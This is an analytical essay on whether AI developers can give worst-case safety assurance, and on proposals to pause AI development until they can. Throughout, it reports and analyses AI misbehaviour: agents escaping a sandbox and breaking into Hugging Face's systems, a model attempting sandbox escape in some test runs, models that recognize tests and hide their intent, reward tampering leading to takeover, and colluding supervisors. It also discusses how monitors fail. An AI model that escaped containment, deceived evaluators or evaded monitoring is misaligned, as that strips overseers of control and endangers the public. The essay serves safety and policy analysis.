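These problems get harder as systems become more general. A model that talks to millions of people can affect the world through anything those people might do, so an adequate world model would have to include human behavior. An adequate specification would have to define catastrophe well enough to exclude every route to it, including ones nobody has thought of.

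Verification also becomes much harder if engineers want to prove something about the assistant's own neural network instead of a short program beside it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* predicts that formal methods will struggle with general-purpose networks, given longstanding concerns about their usefulness and practicality even for more modest software. Better automated theorem provers would help with this part, but they would not show whether the world model was complete or the specification was right.

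### Containing a system that may be misaligned

A developer could also try to meet the requirement by containing the system so that it cannot cause a catastrophe whatever it tries to do. The system's aims would then matter much less, and the developer would instead need worst-case evidence that the containment works.

OpenAI depends heavily on containment during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). The company trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out so that engineers can find and close any gaps.

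That policy followed a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now also monitors them in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

Monitoring has gaps too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix. Since one person found several in three weeks, others probably remain.

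Independent investigators also had difficulty reconstructing the Hugging Face incident. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Investigators working under these limits can learn a lot about a past failure, but they are poorly placed to certify that no other failure is possible.

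Attempts to break out have the same limits as other behavioral tests. If a model fails to escape, the containment held against that model and the methods it tried. A later model may find a new method, and a deceptive one may not try its best method while engineers are watching. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, notes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The evidence from these tests may therefore weaken as the need for it increases.

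Containment also conflicts with usefulness. A system that nobody can communicate with has little value, but a system could cause harm through any channel it uses to give advice or write code. Strict containment might satisfy the requirement for some research systems, but most customers would want a system with much more access.

### Combining the evidence

Since each method has gaps, developers could use several together and present the combined evidence in a safety case. If three safeguards each fail once in a thousand attempts, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion attempts.

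The difficult assumption is that the safeguards fail independently. A system that recognizes a test could, for that reason alone, pass the alignment evaluation, make no attempt to escape the sandbox, and show the monitor only harmless reasoning. The three results would then provide little more evidence than one. Additional safeguards still make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody can justify multiplying their failure rates without evidence that a capable system could not defeat them in the same way.

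Safety cases also aim only for acceptable safety, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that they document the remaining risks. Nuclear operators, for example, accept that there is always some risk of a radiological spill. Under British safety regulation, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an operator to proceed if the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

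This creates a problem for catastrophic AI risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so an ordinary calculation would assign infinite risk to a system with even a negligible chance of causing one. It proposes using the same test of reasonable practicability in this case. The test makes a decision possible by accepting some risk, which the worst-case requirement forbids.

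The paper also criticizes how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. Many of these cases rest mainly on the developer having found no faults at the point of deployment. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its tests, and they keep assessing it until it leaves service. A safety case that ignores this history can become a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has built. A better process would strengthen the argument that an AI system is safe, but the evidence would still come from the methods above.

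### What developers say they can show

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues if it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment, so even a developer who followed them completely would have no safety case for using the model.

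The company's chief executive was blunter in an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, saying, "I believe no lab has solved alignment." Altman also said he was nervous about rumors that some people believed they had solved it well enough to continue training. Those rumors are the closest thing to a claim that alignment itself is already good enough, but he named neither the people nor their method, so others can't check the claim.

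David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October with a public letter. He argued that current tests cannot guarantee that models will behave safely after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Robinson and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disagree about how the company should proceed, but they agree that alignment remains unsolved.

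Anthropic publishes ratings of the risk that its models pose. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk described the risk as very low but not completely negligible. Such a rating is a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, and it does not rule out the risk. Some of the underlying measurements are not reassuring either. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in 200 runs is about 95 percent. A developer with this result could not claim that the model never acts against its instructions, although an attempt need not succeed or lead to a catastrophe.

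These statements are fairly good evidence that no developer has a method that meets the standard. A company that had one would gain a great deal by announcing it, especially after OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, which hurt its competitive position. Companies have other reasons to emphasize danger, such as gaining support for rules that would also bind their rivals. But the technical results, which don't depend on anyone's motives, support the same conclusion.

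### Unavailable now or impossible in principle

How long a halt would last depends on whether the missing method is hard to develop or impossible. This question has a mathematical answer for one important class of methods. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) considers an evaluator who observes only a system's behavior, eventually issues a certificate that nobody can withdraw, and then stops watching.

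Suppose two systems behave identically until they are approved, after which only one continues to behave well. The evaluator has the same evidence about both, so any test must approve them equally often. If the test approves the safe system 95 percent of the time, and the bad system misbehaves in one of every ten tasks after approval, the bad system will misbehave an expected 95 times over the next thousand tasks, while the safe one never will. A stricter or longer test does not reduce that number if it still approves safe systems 95 percent of the time.

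Singh's analysis concerns an outside attacker who interferes with a system, but the same reasoning applies to a system that hides its own aims, if it can tell when the assessment is over. An evaluator can avoid wrongly approving such a system by never issuing a certificate. A rule that required worst-case assurance but accepted only behavioral testing would therefore halt AI development permanently, however much the tests improved.

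The result does not apply if the evaluator keeps monitoring the system and can withdraw approval. In one of Singh's experiments, continued monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 opportunities, although the system also completed fewer tasks. Such monitoring is valuable when the first few violations are tolerable, but it offers much less protection if the first violation is catastrophic.

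The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals, since two systems that behave alike during a test can still differ inside. No comparable result rules out interpretability or formal proof for a particular model. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no single procedure can determine whether every possible program will ever behave in a given way. But a developer needs a proof about only one system, and can design that system to make the proof easier.

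Checking every possible input is impossible in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has 10^500 possible inputs that are just 100 tokens long. A proof would have to use the network's structure to cover vast numbers of inputs at once. Mathematicians routinely use structure to prove statements about infinitely many numbers, so the size of the input space alone does not rule out a proof. However, nobody knows whether large neural networks have enough usable structure, and a proof would still depend on a world model and a specification.

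A developer might therefore meet the requirement sooner by changing the system than by finding a way to assure the existing one. The developer could restrict what the system can do, build it from parts that engineers can verify, or limit it to a setting they can describe completely. Some of the necessary methods already exist for sufficiently narrow systems. No current method provides worst-case assurance for the general-purpose systems that companies are now building, which lack those restrictions.

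## The case for accepting a halt

No current method gives worst-case assurance for general-purpose systems, so a rule requiring it today would halt their development at the rule's threshold. Some researchers accept this and think governments should adopt such a rule anyway. Others also expect a long halt, but care most about specifying what would end it. They disagree about where the threshold should be, how much evidence to require, and who would judge it.

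### Agents that nobody can safely test

In 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). The quotation appears in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Cohen was a fellow. An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to pursue distant goals.

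Cohen explained the reasoning in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A very advanced reinforcement learner would be extremely good at getting reward. To get as much as possible for as long as possible, it would have to remove anything that might interrupt the reward, including people who could switch it off. It would therefore probably try to take over if it were able to.

An earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne sets out the assumptions behind this argument. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and loses little by experimenting with its own inputs. It also does not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would count as success. Suppose developers reward an agent by typing a score into a computer. The agent could conclude that either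 the developers' task or the score is what matters. If it tries both, it will find that controlling the score works every time.

The assumption about tampering is the most doubtful. Cohen concedes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and that nobody knows which feature of human development explains this. A trained agent might likewise end up caring about something other than its score. But a regulator would need evidence that the particular agent had done so, and that evidence is missing.

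Testing does not provide worst-case assurance, because the only sure way to learn whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape is to give it a real one. Testers could instead stage a fake opportunity in a sandbox. Cohen expects this to work until an agent recognizes that the opportunity is fake, which gives it a strong reason to behave well. Even hundreds of papers showing that the trick works would not apply to an agent that recognizes tests. This objection has become stronger since 2024 because some models can now identify a large share of tests when asked.

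Cohen also rejects a popular alternative in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If all the systems are reinforcement learners, an agent that seized control of the reward system could set its supervisors' rewards to the maximum as well as its own. To collude, the supervisors would only have to do nothing. He is more hopeful about supervisors that imitate people, since a chain of them would resemble an ordinary human organization.

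The proposed line is the ability to escape human control and take over infrastructure. Regulators can't measure that directly, so Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources needed to produce them. Regulators could then exempt any system trained with too little computation to pose a threat. He did not commit to a compute threshold, but mentioned powers of ten with exponents from the twenties to the thirties, so the possible thresholds could differ by a factor of billions.

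The ban would still allow many kinds of AI. Cohen would exempt AIs that only imitate human behavior, however well they do it. He has also designed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and is built to maximize only the reward it gets before the door opens. It would gain nothing by influencing the outside world, though its isolation would make it inconvenient for many businesses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world instead of pursuing goals in it. The more of AI's benefits such systems can provide, the fewer we would lose in a halt.

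However, commercial systems have moved toward the class that Cohen wants to ban. In 2024 he described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came mostly from imitating human text. By September 2026, OpenAI was writing safety guidelines specifically for frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning.

Cohen argues that lawmakers should relax the rule once there is a way to verify that an agent able to escape would choose not to, a condition close to worst-case assurance. He accepts that until then the rule will block some harmless agents, and perhaps some "magnificent" ones, because waiting for a precise boundary would leave the dangerous ones unregulated. Lawmakers could end the halt gradually by exempting more designs as researchers learn which are safe.

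### The developer's burden of proof

Under Cohen's rule, a developer may build a planning agent only if regulators can rule out that it could escape. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued more generally that developers should carry the burden of proof.

One argument for this allocation compares the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that a system is unsafe. Suppose that going ahead, compared with waiting, brings a benefit B if the system is safe and a loss L if it is not. Going ahead is worthwhile only if (1 − q)B > qL, which means q < B/(B + L). If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, q has to be below about 0.1 percent. Someone who starts out unsure would need strong evidence to conclude that q is that low, and without such evidence the argument favors waiting.

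Scher and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to human extinction. They consider even a 10 percent chance unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

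The argument won't persuade someone who already puts q at one in a million. Much of the dispute over who should bear the burden of proof is therefore about how likely catastrophe is before anyone has gathered evidence.

Requiring developers to prove safety also gives them a reason to investigate their models, because they can't proceed without knowing whether the models are safe. They have the models, the training records and the staff who understand them. If regulators had to prove danger instead, a developer could benefit from not investigating, since whatever it found might be used to stop it.

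Nuclear power and commercial flight also provide precedents. Carlsmith thinks that a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as the ones those industries make, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. But AI developers do not know how to produce worst-case assurance, whereas aircraft manufacturers know how to produce the evidence their regulators want.

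Supporters can reply that regulators do not approve a drug just because its safety is hard to establish. The comparison is fair for a single product, since patients can usually turn to other treatments. When a rule blocks a whole class of technology, people give up a much larger benefit B by waiting. The burden of proof may still belong with the developer, but how strict the standard should be depends on the size of B.

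### An international agreement to stop

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the risks of advanced AI. They propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without either.

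Developers have already passed this limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models that each used more than ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but the halt on larger training runs would begin as soon as the agreement took effect.

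No developer could get an exemption by showing that its own next general-purpose model was safe. The agreement's technical body could authorize some specialized runs, such as those for narrow medical uses, but in general the halt would end for everyone when the world was ready.

The halt also covers some research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI within the legal limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 calculations today. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to develop dangerous AI. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the network design behind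 today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold.

They want to stop before dangerous systems exist, because afterward governments would have to control the use of those systems as well as the training of new ones. They also want every country to take part. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

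MIRI's researchers want governments to be ready to halt for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and leaders who have planned for a long halt can end it early. This is a good reason to design an agreement that could last for decades, though it does not show that decades will be necessary.

Scher and colleagues doubt that having AI systems do the alignment research would shorten the halt, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. They acknowledge that a long halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, imposing costs on industry, and creating some new opportunities for authoritarian control.

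Their conditions for lifting the restrictions are provisional. They suggest that alignment researchers should have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and that there should be an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments should also have strong controls on the misuse and spread of the technology, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, so the halt could outlast a solution to alignment.

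The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, is much less detailed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The prohibition would cover only superintelligence and set no limit on computation, so companies could keep building ordinary products. Even a perfect proof of safety would not satisfy the condition about public support, because people may reasonably want a say in whether anyone builds such a system at all.

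### Writing the end of the pause into the rule

*RSPs are pauses done right*, by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, also accepts that development might stop for a long time if researchers have not developed a safety test for takeover-capable models by the time developers need it. In his account, companies adopt scaling policies voluntarily, governments turn them into law, and researchers work on the test in the meantime.

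He prefers this to an immediate pause largely for political reasons. Scaling policies cost companies less now, and they can give advocates early successes. Those successes tend to bring advocates more influence, which they can use to win stricter rules. Once most companies have accepted a standard, governments can impose it on the rest relatively easily.

In early 2025, a reviewer of the post thought events had made this plan look worse. The reviewer saw no likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time, or to get durable regulation that covered at least American companies. About a year and a half after publishing its policy, Anthropic had not written the requirements for ASL-4, one of the policy's higher safety levels. The reviewer concluded that scaling policies might be pauses done right if international regulation enforced them, but not if they were voluntary.

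Hubinger replied, correctly, that government regulation had always been part of his account. His argument is therefore a much better case for a law with an exit condition than for a company's promise. Anthropic removed its own pause commitment in 2026, which supports the reviewer's doubt about promises.

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky supported both a pause and scaling policies. He put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at more than 10 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon. He also saw a serious chance that such AI was only a few years away, which he thought was too little time to prepare. If everyone had shared his views in 2023, the world would have paused AI development at the existing state of the art.

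He chose that line because he could not rule out that a modestly larger model would be dangerous. Anyone who stole a model might also make it more dangerous later through improvements cheaper than another large training run. His condition for resuming was that the next step carry negligible catastrophic risk. Meeting it would require enough scientific understanding to be confident of detecting early warning signs quickly.

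Karnofsky was much less sure about the pauses that governments might actually adopt. He thought, with low confidence, that an American law against larger training runs would probably be good, even without international enforcement, if it was meant to last until there was a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. He also thought, with low confidence, that a pause by executive order would probably be bad if the next president was likely to reverse it, enforcement was patchy, and chips and algorithms kept improving.

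Karnofsky supported scaling policies partly because people who disagreed with him about the risk, including those who worried more about falling behind other countries, could support them too. People can agree that certain test results would justify stopping without agreeing that only those results would. He also expected regulation to be necessary, and thought it should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules.

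### The charge that conditional policies hide the need to stop now

Leahy and Gabe reply that the condition for stopping has already been met. They argue that all progress toward human-level general AI should have stopped, because continuing carries more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. They say many people in AI safety agree in private, but consider a stop infeasible and publicly endorse scaling policies instead.

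Leahy and Gabe argue that this silence helps make a stop infeasible. A politician who hears experts recommend scaling policies will conclude there is an acceptable way to continue. When Leahy and Gabe ask for a stop, they are told they are a minority even among people who worry about AI. They also complain that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

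Leahy and Gabe call this lying, which provoked most of the objections. One commenter answered that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that preference. Another asked whether most of the people accused really believe that progress should stop. The post doesn't settle this, since it relies on private conversations.

The charge is reasonable against anyone who supports a conditional policy while hiding a belief that development should stop at once. It does not apply to Karnofsky, who published his preference for an immediate global pause and urged other supporters of scaling policies to be equally open. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One commenter, who found the first half of his post close to their own case for pausing, wondered how far those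 ties explained his conclusion.

Even if every supporter is candid, a conditional policy can mislead people about risks below its threshold. A company that promises to stop at a certain test result may seem to promise that everything before that point is safe. Karnofsky wanted an earlier stop because nobody could be sure that it was.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint without a fixed standard for ending it. His March 2026 case relies on five claims:

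1. Making advanced AI safe takes time.
2. In some realistic scenarios, developers will not have enough time unless something slows them down, and humanity will be killed or permanently lose control.
3. In those scenarios, the safety gained from some delay is worth more than the delay costs.
4. Rival developers and countries can have good reason to slow down together.
5. Governments could make such restraint effective for at least a few years.

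He concludes that societies should build the ability to restrain AI development and use it when safety requires. He argues that anyone who accepts that developers might run out of time but still rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die if that happens.

About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of existential catastrophes unrelated to AI at 0.1 percent. Suppose that safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks. For people who care only about present lives, another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. For those who care about civilization's survival, the threshold is roughly 0.1 points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 percent, which Carlsmith thinks is too high, and recommends at most a few years' delay for the sake of people alive today.

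Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 20 percent and each year of delay removes a fifth of what remains. The first year removes 4 percentage points, and each later year removes less. Delay stops being worthwhile once the yearly reduction falls below the annual background risk.

| Yearly background risk | Delay worth accepting | AI risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's death rate | 3 years | 10% |
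| 0.75%, Carlsmith's death rate | 8 years | 3.4% |
| 0.1%, other existential catastrophes | 17 years | 0.45% |

The starting risk and the rate of progress are invented, so the years are not forecasts. But in every row it makes sense to resume development while a substantial risk remains, whereas a worst-case requirement would keep the halt in place. The table also shows how much the result depends on the weight given to future generations. Carlsmith gives their interests considerable weight and therefore favors at least a few years of delay, and potentially much more.

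A country may prefer not to race to build AI if its rivals also hold back. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If both go slowly, the resulting world order is a compromise between the two countries' preferences.

Suppose survival under your own country's order is worth 1, extinction 0, and survival under your rival's order v, with the value of a compromise halfway between those of the two orders. If your rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9(1 + v)/2, so holding back is better if v is more than one ninth. If your rival races, racing is better for you too, because letting it win is worth only 0.4v. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible agreement could change both decisions.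 An agreement won't work if either government thinks the risk is imaginary or that life under its rival would be almost worthless.

Carlsmith thinks restraint could work mostly because only a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. His doubts are mostly about algorithms, which are harder to monitor. If algorithms kept improving at recent rates, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years with a leader that had stopped advancing. He therefore considers a pause of several years much more realistic than one of several decades. Surveillance thorough enough to stop secret research everywhere would also be frightening.

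His greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if governments merge AI development into one project or if one country uses military dominance to enforce the rules. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. He thinks concerns like these could make the available forms of restraint not worth adopting, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

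Carlsmith also disagrees with advocates about how to use the time a halt would provide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use it to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could later solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a halt would last. He would rather use the time to make AI systems that can safely do alignment research.

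### Whether anyone could tell that a halt should end

| Proposal | Line | Exit condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and co-authors | Planning agents able to escape human control | A way to verify that such agents would not escape | Lawmakers |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10^24 calculations | A record of success, consensus on methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | The United States and China, by consensus |
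| *RSPs are pauses done right* | Models capable of takeover | A test of understanding that nobody has written yet | Governments |
| *We're Not Ready* | The state of the art in 2023 | Negligible catastrophic risk from the next step | Not specified |
| Carlsmith | Each new level of capability | More delay would cost more than it gained | A neutral regulator within a country, with no settled answer between countries |

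Before a survey could measure scientific consensus, someone would have to decide which scientists count, what question to ask them and how many have to agree. These choices could determine the result. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A majority therefore put the risk below 10 percent, but few people would call that a consensus that AI is safe. If instead almost everyone had to agree, a small group who believed alignment was impossible could prolong the halt indefinitely.

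Consensus is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Many of the relevant experts work for companies that a halt would stop, and they could come to agree because the work had become normal. MIRI's additional condition, a record of solving alignment problems over several years, would help guard against this. But Cohen's objection to testing applies to that condition too, because researchers could build an excellent record on systems that do not recognize tests, and it would provide little evidence about the first system that does.

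A negligible risk is harder to recognize than a consensus, because nobody can measure very small probabilities of catastrophe for these systems. Regulators would have to rely on judgment. They would also need to know how many small advances to expect in Karnofsky's sequence, because a risk that looks negligible for one advance may be unacceptable for the whole sequence. If there were 50 advances, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 5 percent. At 1 percent each, it would be about 39 percent.

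Hubinger's proposed test has the advantage that a model would either pass or fail. No one has written the test yet, though, so the condition for ending a halt would be whatever its eventual writers decide. Cohen's condition has a clearer meaning, since an agent able to escape either would or would not do so, but regulators would need a verification method that doesn't yet exist to apply it.

Only Scher and colleagues describe in detail who would decide. A council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent, so either country could keep the halt in place by refusing to lift it. A technical body would update the limits, subject to the council's veto, and MIRI adds that a review conference would meet every three years. Either country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, although the other members could use that time to make sure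 it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The technical body would test new models to decide whether to change the limits, but it would keep the details of its results secret by default, so outside scientists would have trouble checking whether the evidence justified a change. Scher and colleagues also recognize that leaders might abandon the agreement before meeting its conditions if they feared that someone was secretly building superintelligence. The halt would then end because waiting had become more dangerous, and Carlsmith wants regulators to make that kind of comparison openly.

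Carlsmith thinks a regulator within one country could judge safety cases much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. This would be much harder between rival countries, because inspectors would need to see a company's most valuable methods, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspector to pass them on. Stricter exit conditions make the problem worse because they require inspectors to examine more of the system. A single international project would avoid the problem by having the rivals share their methods, but it would concentrate control over the most powerful AI systems in one organization.

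## The case that the requirement is unworkable

Some critics of a worst-case requirement think the risk from advanced AI is small. Others work on that risk full time and still expect the requirement to do more harm than good. They argue that a developer that halted would lose its lead to less careful rivals without persuading anyone of the danger. They also object that no other industry has to meet such a standard, and that a halt could block the research needed to lift it.

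### Stopping alone

Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that responsible developers should not slow down when others will not. He supported a global pause in 2023 and has worked full time at Anthropic since January 2025, but he gives his own views in the piece.

He thinks some companies, which he doesn't name, are close behind the frontier and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He expects the halted company to look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the current political environment, while its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. The halted company would also lose bargaining power. He points out that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and a company that has already stopped has little left to offer in return for others stopping.

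The argument is especially strong against a worst-case requirement, because nobody knows how to meet it. The halt could easily outlast any company's lead.

In 2023, METR suggested that companies adopt an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Under a worst-case requirement, a developer that had to pause might immediately invoke such a clause, announce the danger and keep scaling, since some rival would probably still be scaling too.

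The best reply is that the competition argument applies to a rule that binds one company, not to a law that binds all of them. Karnofsky largely accepts this. If political will surged, he would want governments to adopt a regime inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Every developer would have to make a case that its risks were low, but could choose how to make it. He also would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative.

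He doubts that it does, because he does not think AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both would be better off if both held back. His evidence is that some companies would take advantage of a unilateral pause, but any player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. He needs to show that those companies would also resist a pause that bound everyone, and he does not.

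Agreement between countries is harder still. As part of a broader case against pausing, machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that each country would gain by refusing to sign a pause agreement, or by signing and continuing development in secret. Pausing might be in every country's interest if alignment is as hard as pessimists believe, but she doubts that every government will come to believe this. If only some Western countries paused, she expects the least cautious researchers to join laboratories elsewhere, and illegal projects to rent computing power abroad.

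The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece from August 2026, cites the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as evidence that a shared rule would fail too. There were five recognized nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits American promises to defend allies, more than the treaty, with discouraging others from doing the same. It also criticizes Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, comparing it to unilateral disarmament. But the bill would also restrict related exports, so it might slow some foreign developers too.

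The nuclear record is weaker evidence against treaties than it first appears. Four more countries have become nuclear powers in over fifty years, which is a failure if the goal was none, but that number should be compared with how many there would have been without the treaty. Still, the world has survived those four, whereas a single country that built a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. An AI treaty might therefore have to work better than the nuclear one has.

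The advocacy group PauseAI thinks a treaty could work, and in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* it proposes enforcing one with economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. It expects the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan to control the supply of AI chips tightly enough to keep them from uncooperative states. Belrose sees such readiness to use force as one of the dangers of a pause. A shared rule answers the competition argument only if governments can agree on one and enforcing it is less dangerous than the race it prevents.

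### The grey zone

A law that binds everyone needs political support, and a developer's halt might do little to create it. Karnofsky calls this difficulty the "grey zone", where a developer can make neither a good case that its risks are low nor a broadly convincing case that they are high. He expects developers to spend a long time there.

Anthropic has already faced a less serious risk that it could neither rule out nor demonstrate. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It could keep selling its models meanwhile because it knew how to build the safeguards. If its policy had required a halt instead, it would have spent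 those months unable to show outsiders why the halt was necessary.

A worst-case requirement widens the grey zone, the range of risk in which a developer has to stop but cannot persuade anyone else to. Suppose a developer must stop unless it can show that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 percent, and governments will act only when the evidence puts the risk above 20 percent. The grey zone then runs from 1 to 20 percent. A worst-case requirement lowers the 1 percent threshold almost to zero without changing the 20 percent threshold.

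Outsiders would also learn very little from the halt about whether the system is dangerous. If no method provides worst-case assurance, a developer has to stop at the line either way, so anyone who knows this learns only that the system reached the line. If several halts then pass without any sign of danger, people may start to ignore them, which is why Karnofsky worries about crying wolf.

This objection is much weaker if the halt is not meant as a warning. People don't call it a false alarm when a drug is awaiting approval, because they understand that its maker must first show that it is safe. A halt under a general law could be just as routine. But legislators would have to pass that law before there was compelling evidence of danger, and keep it as the halt became more expensive. They would then have to deal with the grey zone instead of the developer.

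Whether they would do this is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. In February 2026, Karnofsky saw roughly no appetite for regulation aimed at slowing AI immediately. One commenter disagreed, pointing to proposals for moratoriums on data centers and for making developers liable for harm. Such measures slow development gradually and can take effect without anyone showing that a particular model is dangerous. The commenter thought safety advocates had wasted years on conditional commitments instead of campaigning for direct limits.

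Public support does not seem to depend on proof of danger. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports a poll by the organizers, in which 64 percent agreed with the Statement's position and 5 percent supported the status quo. The poll does not measure how long people would accept the drawbacks of a halt, and the organizers had an interest in the result.

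Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Max Tegmark, who leads the institute that organized it, in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*. Ball also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the impulses people have. A reactive government could still adopt a worst-case requirement if voters demanded one early enough, but the requirement would come too late if the government waited for voters to react to a catastrophe.

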